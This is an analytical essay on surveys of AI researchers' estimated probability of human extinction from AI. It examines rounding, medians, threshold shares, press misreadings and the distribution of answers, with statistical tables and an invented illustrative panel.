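There is only weak evidence of clustering at 20%. According to Portfolio, 51% of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more, so a quarter answered at least 10% but less than 25%. Most of that quarter probably chose 10%, 15% or 20%, but the figures don't show how many chose each.

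### Why people round

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, describe rounding as reporting one value whenever the actual number lies in an interval. They found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a University of Michigan survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of future events. Researchers usually take such answers at face value, but many answers may stand for a range.

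A single answer of 30% doesn't show how coarsely someone rounds, so Manski and Molinari looked at each person's answers to a group of questions. Someone who answers 30%, 70% and 20% may be rounding to the nearest ten, so each answer represents an interval up to 10 points wide. Someone who also answers 35% is probably rounding to the nearest five, which shrinks the intervals to 5 points. These widths are assumptions, and a person's real interval could be wider.

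Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, examined responses to the same survey from 2002 to 2014. Each person's rounding habits were quite stable over the years. About half of the respondents rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. People chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5.

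Most ESPAI respondents think the risk of extinction is low, so they are answering in the part of the scale where people tend to be more precise. If they behave like the people in the Michigan survey, many would distinguish between 1% and 2% but not between 48% and 50%. The gaps between the favoured numbers would then widen as the numbers rise, as they do from 1% to 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

The comparison is limited because Giustinelli and colleagues also found that rounding varies by subject, from personal health to the national economy. People can draw on experience and medical records when answering questions about their own health, but there are no past AI catastrophes to draw on, so we might expect more rounding on the extinction questions.

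People round for at least two reasons. Some have a fairly exact belief but report a round number because it is easier to say. Others have only a vague belief and use a round number to convey that, since answering 7% would seem to claim a precision that no one has on this subject. An answer of 5% can come from either group.

### Fifty-fifty

An answer of 50% may be even vaguer, because "fifty-fifty" is also an everyday way of saying "I don't know".

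Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had found a suspicious number of people answering 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies and concluded that the excess came from open-ended questions, where people supply their own number. Some respondents had no idea of the answer, thought "fifty-fifty" and wrote 50. When the researchers offered a scale with explicit options instead, the excess disappeared.

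The ESPAI extinction questions use the open-ended format, so some of the 50% answers may mean "no idea". Others are surely real estimates, and the two can be hard to tell apart even in conversation. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half and compares it to a coin toss. That comparison can express a probability of 50%, but people also use it when they can't tell what will happen.

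AI researchers may be less likely than the public to answer 50% when they mean that they don't know. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2011) started from the hypothesis that 50% is more likely than other answers to mean this, especially among people with little education or poor numeracy. Researchers who publish at machine learning conferences are well educated and numerate, but numeracy helps only if there is something to calculate from. An expert who has thought hard about extinction risk may still conclude that the question can't be answered.

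In the invented panel of 100 answers, eight people answer 50%. If all eight mean "no idea" and we leave them out, the mean falls from 16.2% to 13.3% and the share answering at least 10% falls from 47% to 42%. The median is still 5%.

The crudest correction is to leave out the 50% answers. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, looked instead at ways to redistribute the excess 50% answers across the scale. Either method would leave some uninformative answers in the data. *What can we learn from the fifties?*, a study of survey data on expectations, found that at least 30% of the answers it identified as uninformative were at numbers other than 50%. An AI researcher with no idea of the risk might as easily answer 10%, or repeat a figure from a news report.

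### How wide is a 5%?

An answer often stands for a range, so the table shows the range each of the five common answers would cover under three assumptions about how people round. The last column shows the ranges if people choose the nearest of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

| Answer | Nearest whole percentage | Nearest multiple of 5 | Nearest common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | Never used | 0.5% to 3% |
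| 5% | 4.5% to 5.5% | 2.5% to 7.5% | 3% to 7.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% to 10.5% | 7.5% to 12.5% | 7.5% to 15% |
| 20% | 19.5% to 20.5% | 17.5% to 22.5% | 15% to 35% |
| 50% | 49.5% to 50.5% | 47.5% to 52.5% | 35% to 75% |

If a respondent rounds to the nearest multiple of 5, an answer of 5% can mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. That range is only 5 points wide, but its top is three times its bottom. If a respondent rounds to the nearest common value, an answer of 50% covers a range of 40 points, though the top is only about twice the bottom. Rounding therefore makes low answers less precise in relative terms and high answers less precise in percentage points.

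Some critics think people answer 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. Grace considers this unlikely. People would more naturally round tiny estimates to 0% or 1%, and if 5% meant less than 1%, it would be hard to say what 10% and 50% meant. It would also be odd if many researchers held beliefs above 10% while hardly any held beliefs near 5%. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers. We would expect them to give lower numbers if 5% were a careless way of writing a minute risk.

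Her argument rules out the possibility that researchers commonly answer 5% when they believe the risk is thousands of times smaller. They may still be rounding to 5% from estimates such as 3% or 7%.

Analysts could estimate the intervals person by person. Giustinelli and colleagues infer from someone's other answers how coarsely that person rounds, then replace each answer with the range it probably stands for. The 2023 ESPAI data would allow something similar because, besides answering the long-run question, about half of the respondents gave probabilities on the timing questions, three for each of four tasks. An answer of 5% is probably fairly exact if the respondent typed 35% and 12% there, but probably not if they used only multiples of ten.

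The other approach is to offer ranges from the start. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted the general question but had people choose a range. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. This format shows how wide each answer is, but someone with no idea and someone who has settled on 45% would still tick the same box. It also means the median can only move by jumping from one range to another.

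### Why the median jumps

When answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the median rarely falls between them. It stays at 5% while opinion shifts, then jumps to 10%.

In the panel, 53 of the 100 people answer 5% or less. The table shows what happens if some of those who answer 5% change their answer to 10%.

| People who change from 5% to 10% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 16.3% |
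| 3 | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 16.4% |
| 15 | 10% | 17.0% |

If two people switch their answers from 5% to 10%, the median stays at 5%. If three switch, half the panel is at 5% or below and half is at 10% or above, so the median is by convention the midpoint, 7.5%. If four switch, the median doubles from its starting value to 10%, although the mean rises by only 0.2 points. The median then stays at 10% even if all 15 people who answered 5% switch.

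Large changes among the higher answers do not affect the median. If the 30 people in the panel who answer 20%, 30%, 50% or 70% all answered 90% instead, the mean would nearly double, to 32.1%, but the median would still be 5%.

If few people answer between 5% and 10%, the median mostly depends on whether more or less than half of researchers answer at least 10%. The survey results follow this pattern. The shares for single questions come from Grace and colleagues. The combined share for 2023 is the average share across the three extinction questions, weighted by the number of answers. For 2024, the combined share comes from Portfolio and the median from SMARTmania.

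| Question and year | Answers | At least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact, 2023 | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| 100-year, 2023 | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| Three extinction questions together, 2023 | 2,637 | 46.5% | 5% |
| General, 2023 | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Long-run impact, 2022 | 559 | 48% | 5% |
| Control, 2023 | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Three extinction questions together, 2024 | 1,489 | 51% | 10% |

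The shares rise gradually down the table, from 38% to 51%, but the medians take only two values. The median for the control question in 2023 would have been below 10% if just four to ten of the 661 respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%. The exact number depends on how the 51% was rounded.

This clustering may help explain why the narrower question about control had a higher median than the general question in 2022. Katja Grace suggested that the medians might differ just because different people answered the two questions and the median falls close to the boundary between the 5% and 10% answers.

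A rough calculation shows that she could be right. Suppose that in 2022 the same share of researchers would have answered at least 10% on each question, and that this share was 48%, about the average for the two questions in 2023. With only 149 people answering the general question and 162 the control question, chance alone would produce a median below 10% on the first and 10% on the second about one time in five.

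In the larger 2023 samples, 47% and 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, a difference of 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.4. The wording may well have had an effect, although these results are not conclusive, but the effect would be much smaller than "twice as high" suggests.

### From 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024

The median for the general question doubled between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, but the mean for the three extinction questions together rose by only about a tenth, from about 16.6% to 18.2%. The share of researchers answering at least 10% on those three questions rose from 46.5% to 51%.

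The change is modest in numbers of people. About 759 of the 1,489 respondents in 2024 answered at least 10%, about 67 more than if the share had stayed at 46.5%. That difference was enough to move the combined median across the gap.

The 4.5-point rise in the share is probably more than noise, since it is almost three times its standard error of 1.6 points. A different mix of questions wouldn't explain it either, because weighting the three 2023 questions equally gives 46.3% instead of 46.5%. So respondents gave somewhat higher answers in 2024 than in 2023, though they were not all the same people.

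The median could have doubled with little change in what the typical researcher believes. If people round to the nearest multiple of 5, the median belief was between 2.5% and 7.5% in 2023 and between 7.5% and 12.5% in 2024. It could have risen from 7.4% to 7.6%, or from 3% to 12%. A small rise is much more likely, because the share of researchers who answered 10% or more changed little.

A year earlier, the share answering at least 10% on the long-run question fell by 10 points, a larger shift than the one in 2024, but the median stayed at 5%. Clustering at round numbers may also exaggerate the fall in the median for an extremely good outcome on the same question, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

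The combined median in 2024 was 10%, but it would have been lower if just 8 to 22 of the 1,489 people had given a lower answer. Leaving out about 30 people (2% of the sample) who typed 50 to mean "no idea" would also have brought it below 10%.

Raising the median above 10% would take a much larger shift in answers, because about half of all researchers would have to answer more than 10%, and only 33 of the 100 people in the panel do. If the real answers are similar, concern could grow considerably in future rounds while the median stays at 10%.

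## The share at or above 10%

AI Impacts reports both the median and the percentage of respondents who answered at least 10%. That percentage changes whenever anyone's answer crosses 10%, while the median tends to stay at 5% or 10%.

The table below gives the share for each question. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The number of people is the share multiplied by the number of answers. For the 2023 long-run and control questions, this calculation uses the more exact shares of 37.8% and 51.4% published by the news site DailyAI.

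| Year and question | Answers | At least 10% | People (approximate) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, long-run impact | 559 | 48% | 268 | 4.1 points |
| 2023, long-run impact | 2,704 | 38% | 1,022 | 1.8 points |
| 2023, 100-year | 655 | 41% | 269 | 3.8 points |
| 2023, general | 1,321 | 47% | 621 | 2.7 points |
| 2023, control | 661 | 51% | 340 | 3.8 points |
| 2024, three extinction questions together | 1,489 | 51% | 759 | 2.5 points |

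The 2024 figures also include the share of respondents who answered at least 25%. That share was 26%, or about 387 people, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

The margins come from the standard error of a share, which for a share *s* and *n* answers is:

√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

For the general question in 2023, the standard error is the square root of 0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321, or about 1.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 2.7 points. If the 1,321 people were a random sample of a much larger group of researchers, the share in the whole group would probably be between 44% and 50%. For the control question, the range is 48% to 55%, so it is unclear whether a majority of the larger group would answer at least 10%. These margins account only for chance in sampling, and not for the possibility that researchers who reply to surveys think differently from those who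 don't.

Grace and colleagues summarise the 2023 results by saying that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, "depending on how we asked". The two ends of that range come from different questions, the long-run question and the control question, so it is not a margin of error around a single figure.

### "At least" or "greater than"?

In the abstract of the journal paper, Grace and colleagues write that the 2023 shares are of respondents who gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in the section on the extinction questions they write "greater than". The same inconsistency appeared when the results first came out in January 2024. DailyAI wrote "at least" just above a post it reproduced from AI Impacts, which had written "over 10%". Only "at least" includes respondents who answered exactly 10%.

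"At least 10%" is the correct phrase, not "more than 10%", because the median answer to the control question is 10%. The group described contains 340 of the question's 661 respondents (51.4%), and the median is the 331st highest answer. If all 340 had answered more than 10%, the median would also be above 10%, so some of them must have answered exactly 10%.

This test doesn't work for the general and 100-year questions, because fewer than half of their respondents are in the group. But Grace and colleagues list the shares for all three questions together, and elsewhere in the paper describe the same 41% to 51% as the share giving "at least 10%".

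In the invented panel of 100 people, 47 answer 10% or more, but only 33 answer more than 10%. The other 14 answer exactly 10%, so saying that 47% of the panel answered "more than 10%" would overstate the true figure by about two-fifths.

In 2024, most respondents put the risk at 10% or higher, but no more than half put it above 10%, since the median for the three extinction questions together was 10%. At least 26% put it above 10%, since that many answered 25% or more.

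### Why 10% is a sensitive place to cut

The next table shows how many people in the panel are at or above various thresholds, and how many are strictly above them.

| Threshold | At or above | Above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 68 |
| 5% | 62 | 47 |
| 7% | 47 | 47 |
| 10% | 47 | 33 |
| 15% | 33 | 33 |
| 20% | 33 | 22 |
| 50% | 15 | 7 |

The two columns agree at 7% and 15% because nobody in the panel gives those answers. At a popular answer such as 10%, changing "at or above" to "above" excludes everyone who chose it. An analyst could avoid the problem by using 7% as the cutoff, but readers would wonder why the analyst chose that number.

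Rounding adds to the uncertainty. If everyone rounds to the nearest multiple of 5, the published share is the share of people who believe the risk is at least 7.5%.

The 10% threshold is also close to the middle of the distribution, so a small change in the share, such as from 47% to 51%, can change its description from "nearly half" to "most". Other thresholds give very different impressions of the same opinions. In 2024, for example, someone who wanted to reassure the public could truthfully say that about three-quarters of respondents put the risk below 25%.

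### What a threshold share leaves out

The share at or above 10% depends only on whether each answer reaches 10%, so an answer of 10% counts the same as 95%, and 9% counts the same as zero. The 47 people in the panel who answered at least 10% gave an average of 32%. If they had all answered exactly 10%, the panel's mean would fall from 16.2% to 5.7%, but the share would still be 47%.

The share is therefore a poor guide to how large researchers think the risk is, but it is more useful for showing how many of them take the risk seriously. Grace writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that this would rightly reassure the public if it were true. A share of 47% refutes that assumption, however far above 10% the individual answers are.

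Reporting the share at or above a second threshold narrows the possible range of the mean. If we knew only that 51% of the 2024 respondents answered at least 10%, the mean could be anywhere from about 5% to 56%. It would be lowest if 51% answered exactly 10% and the rest answered zero, and highest if 51% answered 100% and the rest answered just under 10%. Also knowing that 26% answered at least 25% narrows the range to between 9% and 37%. The actual mean was 18.2%.

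Surveys can also let respondents set their own threshold. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. In that survey, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One researcher might call a 1% chance plausible and another might not use the word for anything below 20%, so we can't tell what probability the 36% had in mind, whereas a 10% threshold is the same for everyone.

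The share at or above 10% also doesn't measure how researchers rank this risk against others. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. That study used a different sample and method, but both results could be true of the same people. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

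### Misreadings in the press

In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Reports often omit either the share of respondents (47%) or the probability (at least 10%), or confuse the two.

The median can be misread in the same way. A reader could easily take a median answer of 5% to mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction and the rest do not. The mistake is hard to notice because about 5% of respondents to the general question did answer 70% or more. But the median would still be 5% if nobody had answered above 20%.

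In its report on the 2023 survey, the technology news site VentureBeat included "at least a 10% chance" in a list of what respondents said. This makes the threshold sound like the group's shared estimate, but roughly half or more of the respondents gave a lower number, depending on the question's wording. A Gizmodo caption instead understates the share at or above 10%. It says "some researchers" see at least a 10% chance that humans will lose control of AI and go extinct as a result, although 51% of those who answered the control question gave at least 10%.

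Forty-eight percent of the optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Gizmodo also wrote that roughly half of the optimists saw a "non-zero" possibility of extinction. This makes them sound more confident than they were, because anyone who answered 1% or 2% also saw a non-zero possibility but isn't part of the 48%.

The mean answer to the general question was about three times the 5% median, so mistaking the median for a mean makes the group seem less worried than it is.

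The 10% in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) comes from one person, not a survey. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next ten years at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the article attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which would end much sooner. The article appeared in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published a median of 10%, so readers could easily have confused the two figures. But Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years, while the general question has no time limit and includes disempowerment.

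When one person says "at least 10%", they are giving a lower limit for their own estimate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, puts the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, a number he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania. In the survey, by contrast, each respondent gave a specific number, and AI Impacts chose the 10% threshold when it counted the answers.

### How many people answered in 2022?

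The best-known claim about this share is that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the claim's spread in 2023 to a popular talk by the technology critic Tristan Harris. On his website, Harris wrote that half of AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance" that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in *Time* but didn't mention control.

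Harris's version is close to the control question, which had a median of 10% in 2022, but it leaves out disempowerment and describes the respondents as if they were all AI researchers. The popular version also drops "or greater", so it sounds as if half the field agreed on a number.

Sundin objected mainly that few people had answered. AI Impacts had written to 4,271 researchers, of whom 162 answered the control question and 149 the general one. Sundin divided 162 by 4,271 to get a response rate of 4% for the control question. He also criticised the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had written in the *New York Times* of "over 700 top academics". That figure is close to the 738 who took any part in the survey, which is more than four times the 162 who answered the control question.

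Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* made the same complaint and quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had pointed out that only 81 people put the probability at 10% or higher. The article called it "quite a stretch" to present them as half of all AI researchers.

The figure of 81 is half of 162, and it is probably slightly too low. The median of 162 answers is halfway between the 81st and 82nd highest. If only 81 people had answered 10% or more, the 82nd highest answer would be below 10%, so the median could be 10% only if the 81st were above 10%. That would mean nobody had answered exactly 10%. Since 10% is such a popular answer, at least 82 people almost certainly gave 10% or more.

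Grace replies to this kind of criticism that hardly anyone who saw a question skipped it. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, who are therefore no more or less worried on average than the rest. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a regular question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped question.

Sundin's 4% therefore counts people who never saw the question as if they had declined to answer it. The extinction questions came at the end of the survey, so a fairer response rate is the share of invited researchers who finished it. In 2022 that was 536 of 4,271, or about 13%. That rate is still low, and random assignment can't correct for differences between the people who took the survey and those who ignored the invitation.

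The small sample also limits precision, even with random assignment. With 162 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

Grace's figures on skipped questions are for 2023, when 95% of respondents finished the survey. Only 73% finished in 2022, so skipped questions could bias that year's results more. In 2022, 179 respondents didn't answer the long-run question. Among those who did, 48% answered 10% or more. That share would be 36% of all respondents if everyone who skipped the question would have answered less than 10%, and 61% if they would all have answered 10% or more. The same calculation for the three extinction questions in 2023 gives a much narrower range, from 44% to 49%.

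The critics were right that the 2022 extinction questions were weak evidence for a claim about all AI researchers. But more than three times as many people answered the long-run question, and a similar share of their answers were at or above 10%. Grace (2022) explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that she added the two explicit extinction questions because "extremely bad" had come to seem ambiguous. She took the answers as a sign that respondents had not been exaggerating lesser disasters.

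In the 2023 round, about four times as many people answered the control question, and again about half of them answered at least 10%. Techdirt had also criticized the 2022 survey because no peer-reviewed journal had published it. That objection no longer applied once the journal paper covering both rounds appeared in October 2025.

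## The upper tail and who is in it

The upper tail consists of researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or more. Outside the survey, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts him with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers the chance effectively zero.

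### How large the tail is

Grace and colleagues use no threshold above 10% in their journal paper on the 2023 round. The open data would give exact counts at higher thresholds, but the summary figures for the general question already limit what those counts could be.

Between 5% and 26% of the 1,321 respondents answered 50% or more. The lower limit comes from the 95th percentile, which was 70%, so at least 5% of the group, or about 66 people, answered 70% or more. The upper limit comes from the mean, which was 16.2%. Half the group answered at least 5%, 47% at least 10%, and 5% at least 70%. If everyone had given the lowest answer that fits these figures, the mean would have been just under 8%, a little over 8 points below the actual mean. Moving 1% of the group from an answer of 10% to an answer of 50% adds 0.4 points to the mean, so at most about 21% of the group could have answered 50%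 or more in addition to the 5% who answered at least 70%.

At least one person answered 100%, and no more than 5% of the group answered above 70%, so between one person and 5% of the group answered 90% or more.

For 2024, Portfolio reports that 26% of estimates were 25% or higher, so at most 26% were 50% or higher. That share could even be zero, because the mean of 18.2% is possible without any estimates that high.

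The tail is thinner on the long-run impact question, where respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. In 2023, one in ten respondents gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad", a chance of 25% or more.

Language models rarely give answers this high. Kauk put the general question to 241 of them, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk warns that AI systems may give the impression of a consensus on this risk that does not exist among people. Someone who asks a chatbot will probably get an estimate near 10% and not learn that some researchers answered 70%.

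### Why "heavy tail" is a loose description

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values become rare only slowly, as with personal wealth. If someone with a billion dollars joins 1,320 people who have no savings, the group's average rises from zero to about $757,000.

The answers are strongly right-skewed, but the scale is bounded, so no single answer can move the mean much. The highest possible answer, 100%, is only about six times the mean. A respondent who switched from 0% to 100% would raise the mean by less than 0.08 percentage points, so it takes dozens of high estimates to move it noticeably.

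### Fitting a curve to the answers

A beta distribution is a curve for quantities that lie between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape. Its height at a probability *x* is proportional to:

*x*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1)

If *a* is below 1, the curve rises steeply towards 0%. If *b* is below 1, it also rises steeply towards 100%.

The mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* are enough to find both numbers:

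*a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*) / *s*² − 1

For the general question in 2023, *m* is 0.162 and *s* is 0.23, so *a* + *b* is 0.1358 / 0.0529 − 1, or 1.57. Multiplying this by *m* gives *a* = 0.25, which leaves *b* = 1.31. The table compares this curve with the survey.

| Statistic | Fitted curve | 2023 survey, general question |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.6% | 5% |
| Share at or above 10% | 39% | 47% |
| Share at or above 25% | 24% | – |
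| Share at or above 50% | 11% | Between 5% and 26% |
| Share at or above 70% | 5% | At least 5% |
| Share at or above 90% | 1% | At most 5% |
| 95th percentile | 70% | 70% |

The calculation used only the mean and the standard deviation, but the curve also comes close to the median and matches the 95th percentile. A single smooth curve can therefore account for both the many answers near zero and those of 70% or more, so we don't need to assume a separate group of alarmed researchers.

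The curve puts the share of respondents at or above 10% 8 points lower than the survey does, a gap of about 100 people and well outside the 2.7-point margin of error. Fits to the other two extinction questions also fall short. For the control question, which had a mean of 19.4% and a standard deviation of 26 points, the curve puts 43% of respondents at or above 10%, compared with 51% in the survey. For the 100-year question, with a mean of 14.4% and a standard deviation of 22.2 points, the figures are 35% and 41%.

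Rounding explains part of the gap. On the curve for the general question, about 4% of people have estimates between 7.5% and 10%. If they all round up to 10%, the share at 10% or more rises from 39% to 43%. For rounding alone to bring it to 47%, everyone with an estimate above 5.8% would have to answer 10% or more, which seems like too much rounding. The curve may also put too many people near zero, with 29% below 0.5%.

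How people round also affects the estimate for the upper tail. If they round to the nearest multiple of 5, the curve implies that 12% answer 50% or more. If they round to the nearest of a few favourite numbers, so that everyone whose estimate is between 35% and 75% answers 50%, the share is 18%. That would be roughly 160 to 240 of the 1,321 respondents, some of whom may have answered 50% because they had no idea.

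### Two camps or one continuum?

The fitted curve peaks at zero and slopes down to 100%, which looks like a single range of opinion with a long upper tail. The fit couldn't reveal a second group in the middle of the scale, because a beta curve can't peak both there and at zero.

A mix of two groups could produce the same summary figures. Suppose 80% of researchers give answers that average 6.5%, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and the other 20% give answers that average 55%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The combined mean would be 16.2% and the standard deviation 23 points, as in the survey. The median could be 5% and the 95th percentile 70%.

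A proper test of the extinction estimates would need the individual answers and a separate analysis, because the open-source code described in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* is for timing forecasts.

A standard test for multiple peaks would find them at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% because people favor round numbers. Treating each answer as a range would reduce this problem. The analyst could then check whether two overlapping groups fit the data much better than one flexible curve, and whether the result holds on both linear and logarithmic scales.

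Even a clear second peak would show only that answers cluster. The word "camp" would mean little unless the same people also differed from the rest on other questions. An analyst could check, for example, whether those who answered 50% or more on an extinction question also gave unusually high answers on the long-run question.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. 5% chose "much slower" and 16% chose "much faster", while the remaining 80% or so chose the current speed or something slightly faster or slower. This hints that researchers are not split into two hostile camps, since we would then expect more of them to choose the extremes. But the respondents could easily include a small group of very worried people.

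### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field concluded that AI experts have two distinct outlooks, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts on LinkedIn and the participants in the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

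Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field drew a network linking any two statements whose ratings correlated at 0.25 or higher. People who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a badly behaved system. Those who thought that AI systems would develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

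These clusters group statements, and Field did not test whether the respondents also fall into two groups. A smooth range of opinion, from people who trust the off switch completely to people who don't trust it at all, would produce the same correlations. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, since one rating accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

Many respondents mixed the two outlooks. Forty-three percent agreed with the "tool" statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed with the "agent" statement that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both.

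Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. For 63%, the term was either new or something they had only heard of. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, though the abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

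In Field's survey, people who knew more about AI safety ideas were more worried. One of these ideas was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

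The safety researchers account for some of this difference. Their average ratings for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average for the off-switch statement was 1.29 out of 5, so none of the seven could have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 20 to 26 people who knew about scalable oversight, a little over 20% of the rest of that group agreed. That is still well below 41%, but it represents only three or four people who agreed.

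Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply to his survey. The survey offers a plausible account of what researchers disagree about, but he didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe, so we can't tell whether people with the "agent" outlook would answer 15% or 90%.

### Who gives higher answers in ESPAI

ESPAI asks respondents how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace explains that the five options run from "very little" to "a great deal", which is illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". In 2023, 10.3% chose "a great deal".

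The median answer to the extinction questions was modestly higher among people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" (9%) than among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" (5%). Because the first group's median was 9%, at most half of that group answered 10% or more, compared with 46.5% of all respondents.

Grace and colleagues report a much larger difference on the long-run question. In their appendix, 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But another table in the same appendix lists a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered more than 10%.

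The 71% figure doesn't fit the overall result either. About 1,022 of the 2,704 people who answered the question gave at least 10%. If that group included 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought more and 34% of the 621 who had thought less, it included only about 20 of the remaining 970.

The 71% may have been swapped with another number, 41%. In the same table, 41% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely *good* outcome more than a 10% chance, which contradicts their median of 15% for that outcome. Swapping the two numbers removes both contradictions, if "more than 10%" means "at least 10%".

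| Amount of thought | People | At least 10% on "extremely bad", as published | With 41% and 71% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very little" or "a little" | 621 | 34% | 34% |
| Everyone else (calculated) | About 970 | 2% | 37% |
| "A lot" or "a great deal" | 1,113 | 71% | 41% |

After the swap, the share rises steadily with how much thought people have given the subject. Checking the open data would confirm or refute this explanation. If it is right, people who have thought more about the subject give higher answers, but the difference is 7 points rather than 37.

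Grace and colleagues report that seniority makes little difference to the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Group | At least 5% on "extremely bad" |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
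| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

The share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance shows no clear pattern by citations or PhD date. It falls with time in the field, but is still 48% among people with at least 20 years' experience, so concern isn't confined to newcomers. The citation groups overlap, since everyone with 10,000 citations also has at least 100.

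Other differences are also small. Academics and people in industry both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. The median was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America, though answers cluster at those two numbers, which may exaggerate the gap. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

All these comparisons use medians or thresholds of 5% and 10%, so they show little about who answers 50% or more. If 12% to 18% of respondents to the general question are in the upper tail, the 10.3% with a particular interest in the subject couldn't account for all of it, even if every one of them answered 50% or more.

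### Does thinking cause worry, or worry cause thinking?

Perhaps researchers who have thought more about the risk give higher answers because it is easy to dismiss at first but looks more serious on reflection. In that case they are the best informed, and their answers deserve extra weight. Or people who are already worried may spend more time on the subject, while those who find it far-fetched soon stop thinking about it. Then the amount of thought is a sign of worry and little evidence of who is right. Grace and colleagues mention both possibilities and do not choose between them.

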